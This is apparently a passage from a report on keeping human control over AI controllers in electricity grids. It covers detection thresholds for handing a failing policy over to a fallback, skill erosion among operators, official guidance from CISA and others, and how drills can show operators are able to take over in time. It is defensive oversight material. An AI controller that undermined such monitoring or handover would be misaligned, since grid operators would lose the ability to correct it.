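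Engineers have to balance early detection against false handovers. If the prediction is off by more than 5 percentage points in 2 percent of normal cycles, a rule that hands over after one such error would do so about 40 times a week. Requiring three in a row would reduce this to about once in 14 months if the errors were independent, but real errors cluster, so false handovers would be more frequent. The stricter rule also adds 10 minutes to $t_{\text{detect}}$, which is too long if a line trips after 15 minutes. Checking every minute would reduce the extra delay to 2 minutes, although consecutive errors would then be even less independent.

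After the signal, the fallback takes over the grid in the state the policy left it. A rule-based controller that works well from the normal layout may fail when the policy has split three substations. Engineers should test the fallback from states that the policy has produced, including bad ones. They also need a rule for returning control to the policy, such as waiting for an hour without large prediction errors. Otherwise, the two controllers may keep replacing each other.

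Sharma and Pursiainen point to the international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), which covers transfer of control and how a system reacts to uncertainty. They conclude that greater autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. CISA adds that contracts should let the operator decide when to disable a supplier's AI features. Without that right, a utility might detect a failing policy and still have to call the supplier to disable it.

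### Keeping people able to take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make a human operator a weaker fallback. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to step in when something unusual happens and the work is hardest, but is out of practice because the machine does the routine work. Bainbridge also argued that people are bad at watching for rare events, and that early automated plants relied on staff who had learned their skills by running the process manually, which their successors would not have done.

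A more robust policy leaves operators less prepared to take over, unless they practise in some other way. Suppose a control room deals with 20 cases of congestion a week and a policy handles 95 percent of them. That leaves one case a week, probably one that the policy found too difficult. With five teams working in shifts, each team handles a case about every five weeks. If the policy improves to 99 percent, each team handles one about every 25 weeks.

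Evidence from control rooms is mostly indirect. CISA lists skill erosion and misread AI outputs as risks of using AI, the former from heavy reliance on it, but gives no measurements of either. Dispatchers could end up managing congestion as rarely as they restore the grid after a blackout, and they would then need similar training for it. Sharma and Pursiainen note that stress narrows attention and makes misjudgements more common, so a dispatcher who performs well in a quiet exercise may do worse in an emergency.

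The loss can extend beyond individual skills. Price (2026) warns in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* that training and career pipelines could collapse if employers assume permanent automation is imminent. A utility that stopped hiring trainee dispatchers might not notice the effect until its experienced staff retired years later.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that is impossible. Running the grid by hand for one hour in twenty gives up at most 5 percent of a policy's savings, if those savings are spread evenly over time. Simulator practice gives up none of the savings and can include dangerous faults, so combining the two is probably best.

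### What official and policy bodies ask of operators

CISA's guidance is the most specific official advice, but it is voluntary. It tells operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, build in failsafes, and include AI failures in their emergency plans. It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for industrial equipment. It leaves operators to decide how poor a policy's outputs must become before the fallback takes over, and how quickly the switch must happen. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act and the NIST concept note don't specify these limits either.

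The guidance includes numerical targets in a fictional example about predicting generator failures. The AI system should reduce downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent, and improve equipment effectiveness by 10 percent. These targets all measure performance in normal use. The example requires erroneous alarms to be "rare" but doesn't define the word. It sets no target for performance with faulty sensors or for recovery.

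NERC's recent action concerns AI as a user of electricity. Its May alert and the proposals that NERC and the grid operator PJM each sent to the federal energy regulator in November were about computing loads, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). They address a disturbance that a learned controller may have to handle, but give a utility no guidance on how robust that controller should be.

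Policy researchers are more worried about the pace of adoption. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare it with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created security problems they still struggle with. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course, so they want safeguards now, before changes become too expensive. Their argument supports preserving the ability to recover, since a utility that has dismantled its manual procedures cannot restore them in an emergency.

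There is less agreement on whether more AI is part of the solution. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* that attackers are using AI to target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. Its 18 recommendations to the US government include support for AI-based cyber defence in industrial systems. CISA also sees uses for AI in detecting threats, but warns that adding AI to these systems can create new ways in for attackers. Both can be right, so an operator would have to test whether a particular defence prevents more attacks than it enables.

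An operator can turn the official advice into a requirement by starting from the physical deadline. For the line that trips after 15 minutes, the operator might require staff or a backup controller to detect a failed policy and relieve the line within 12 minutes in at least 95 percent of unannounced drills. Showing that success rate with 95 percent confidence takes 59 drills without a failure. At one drill a week, this would take a little over a year, but the dispatchers would need the practice anyway.
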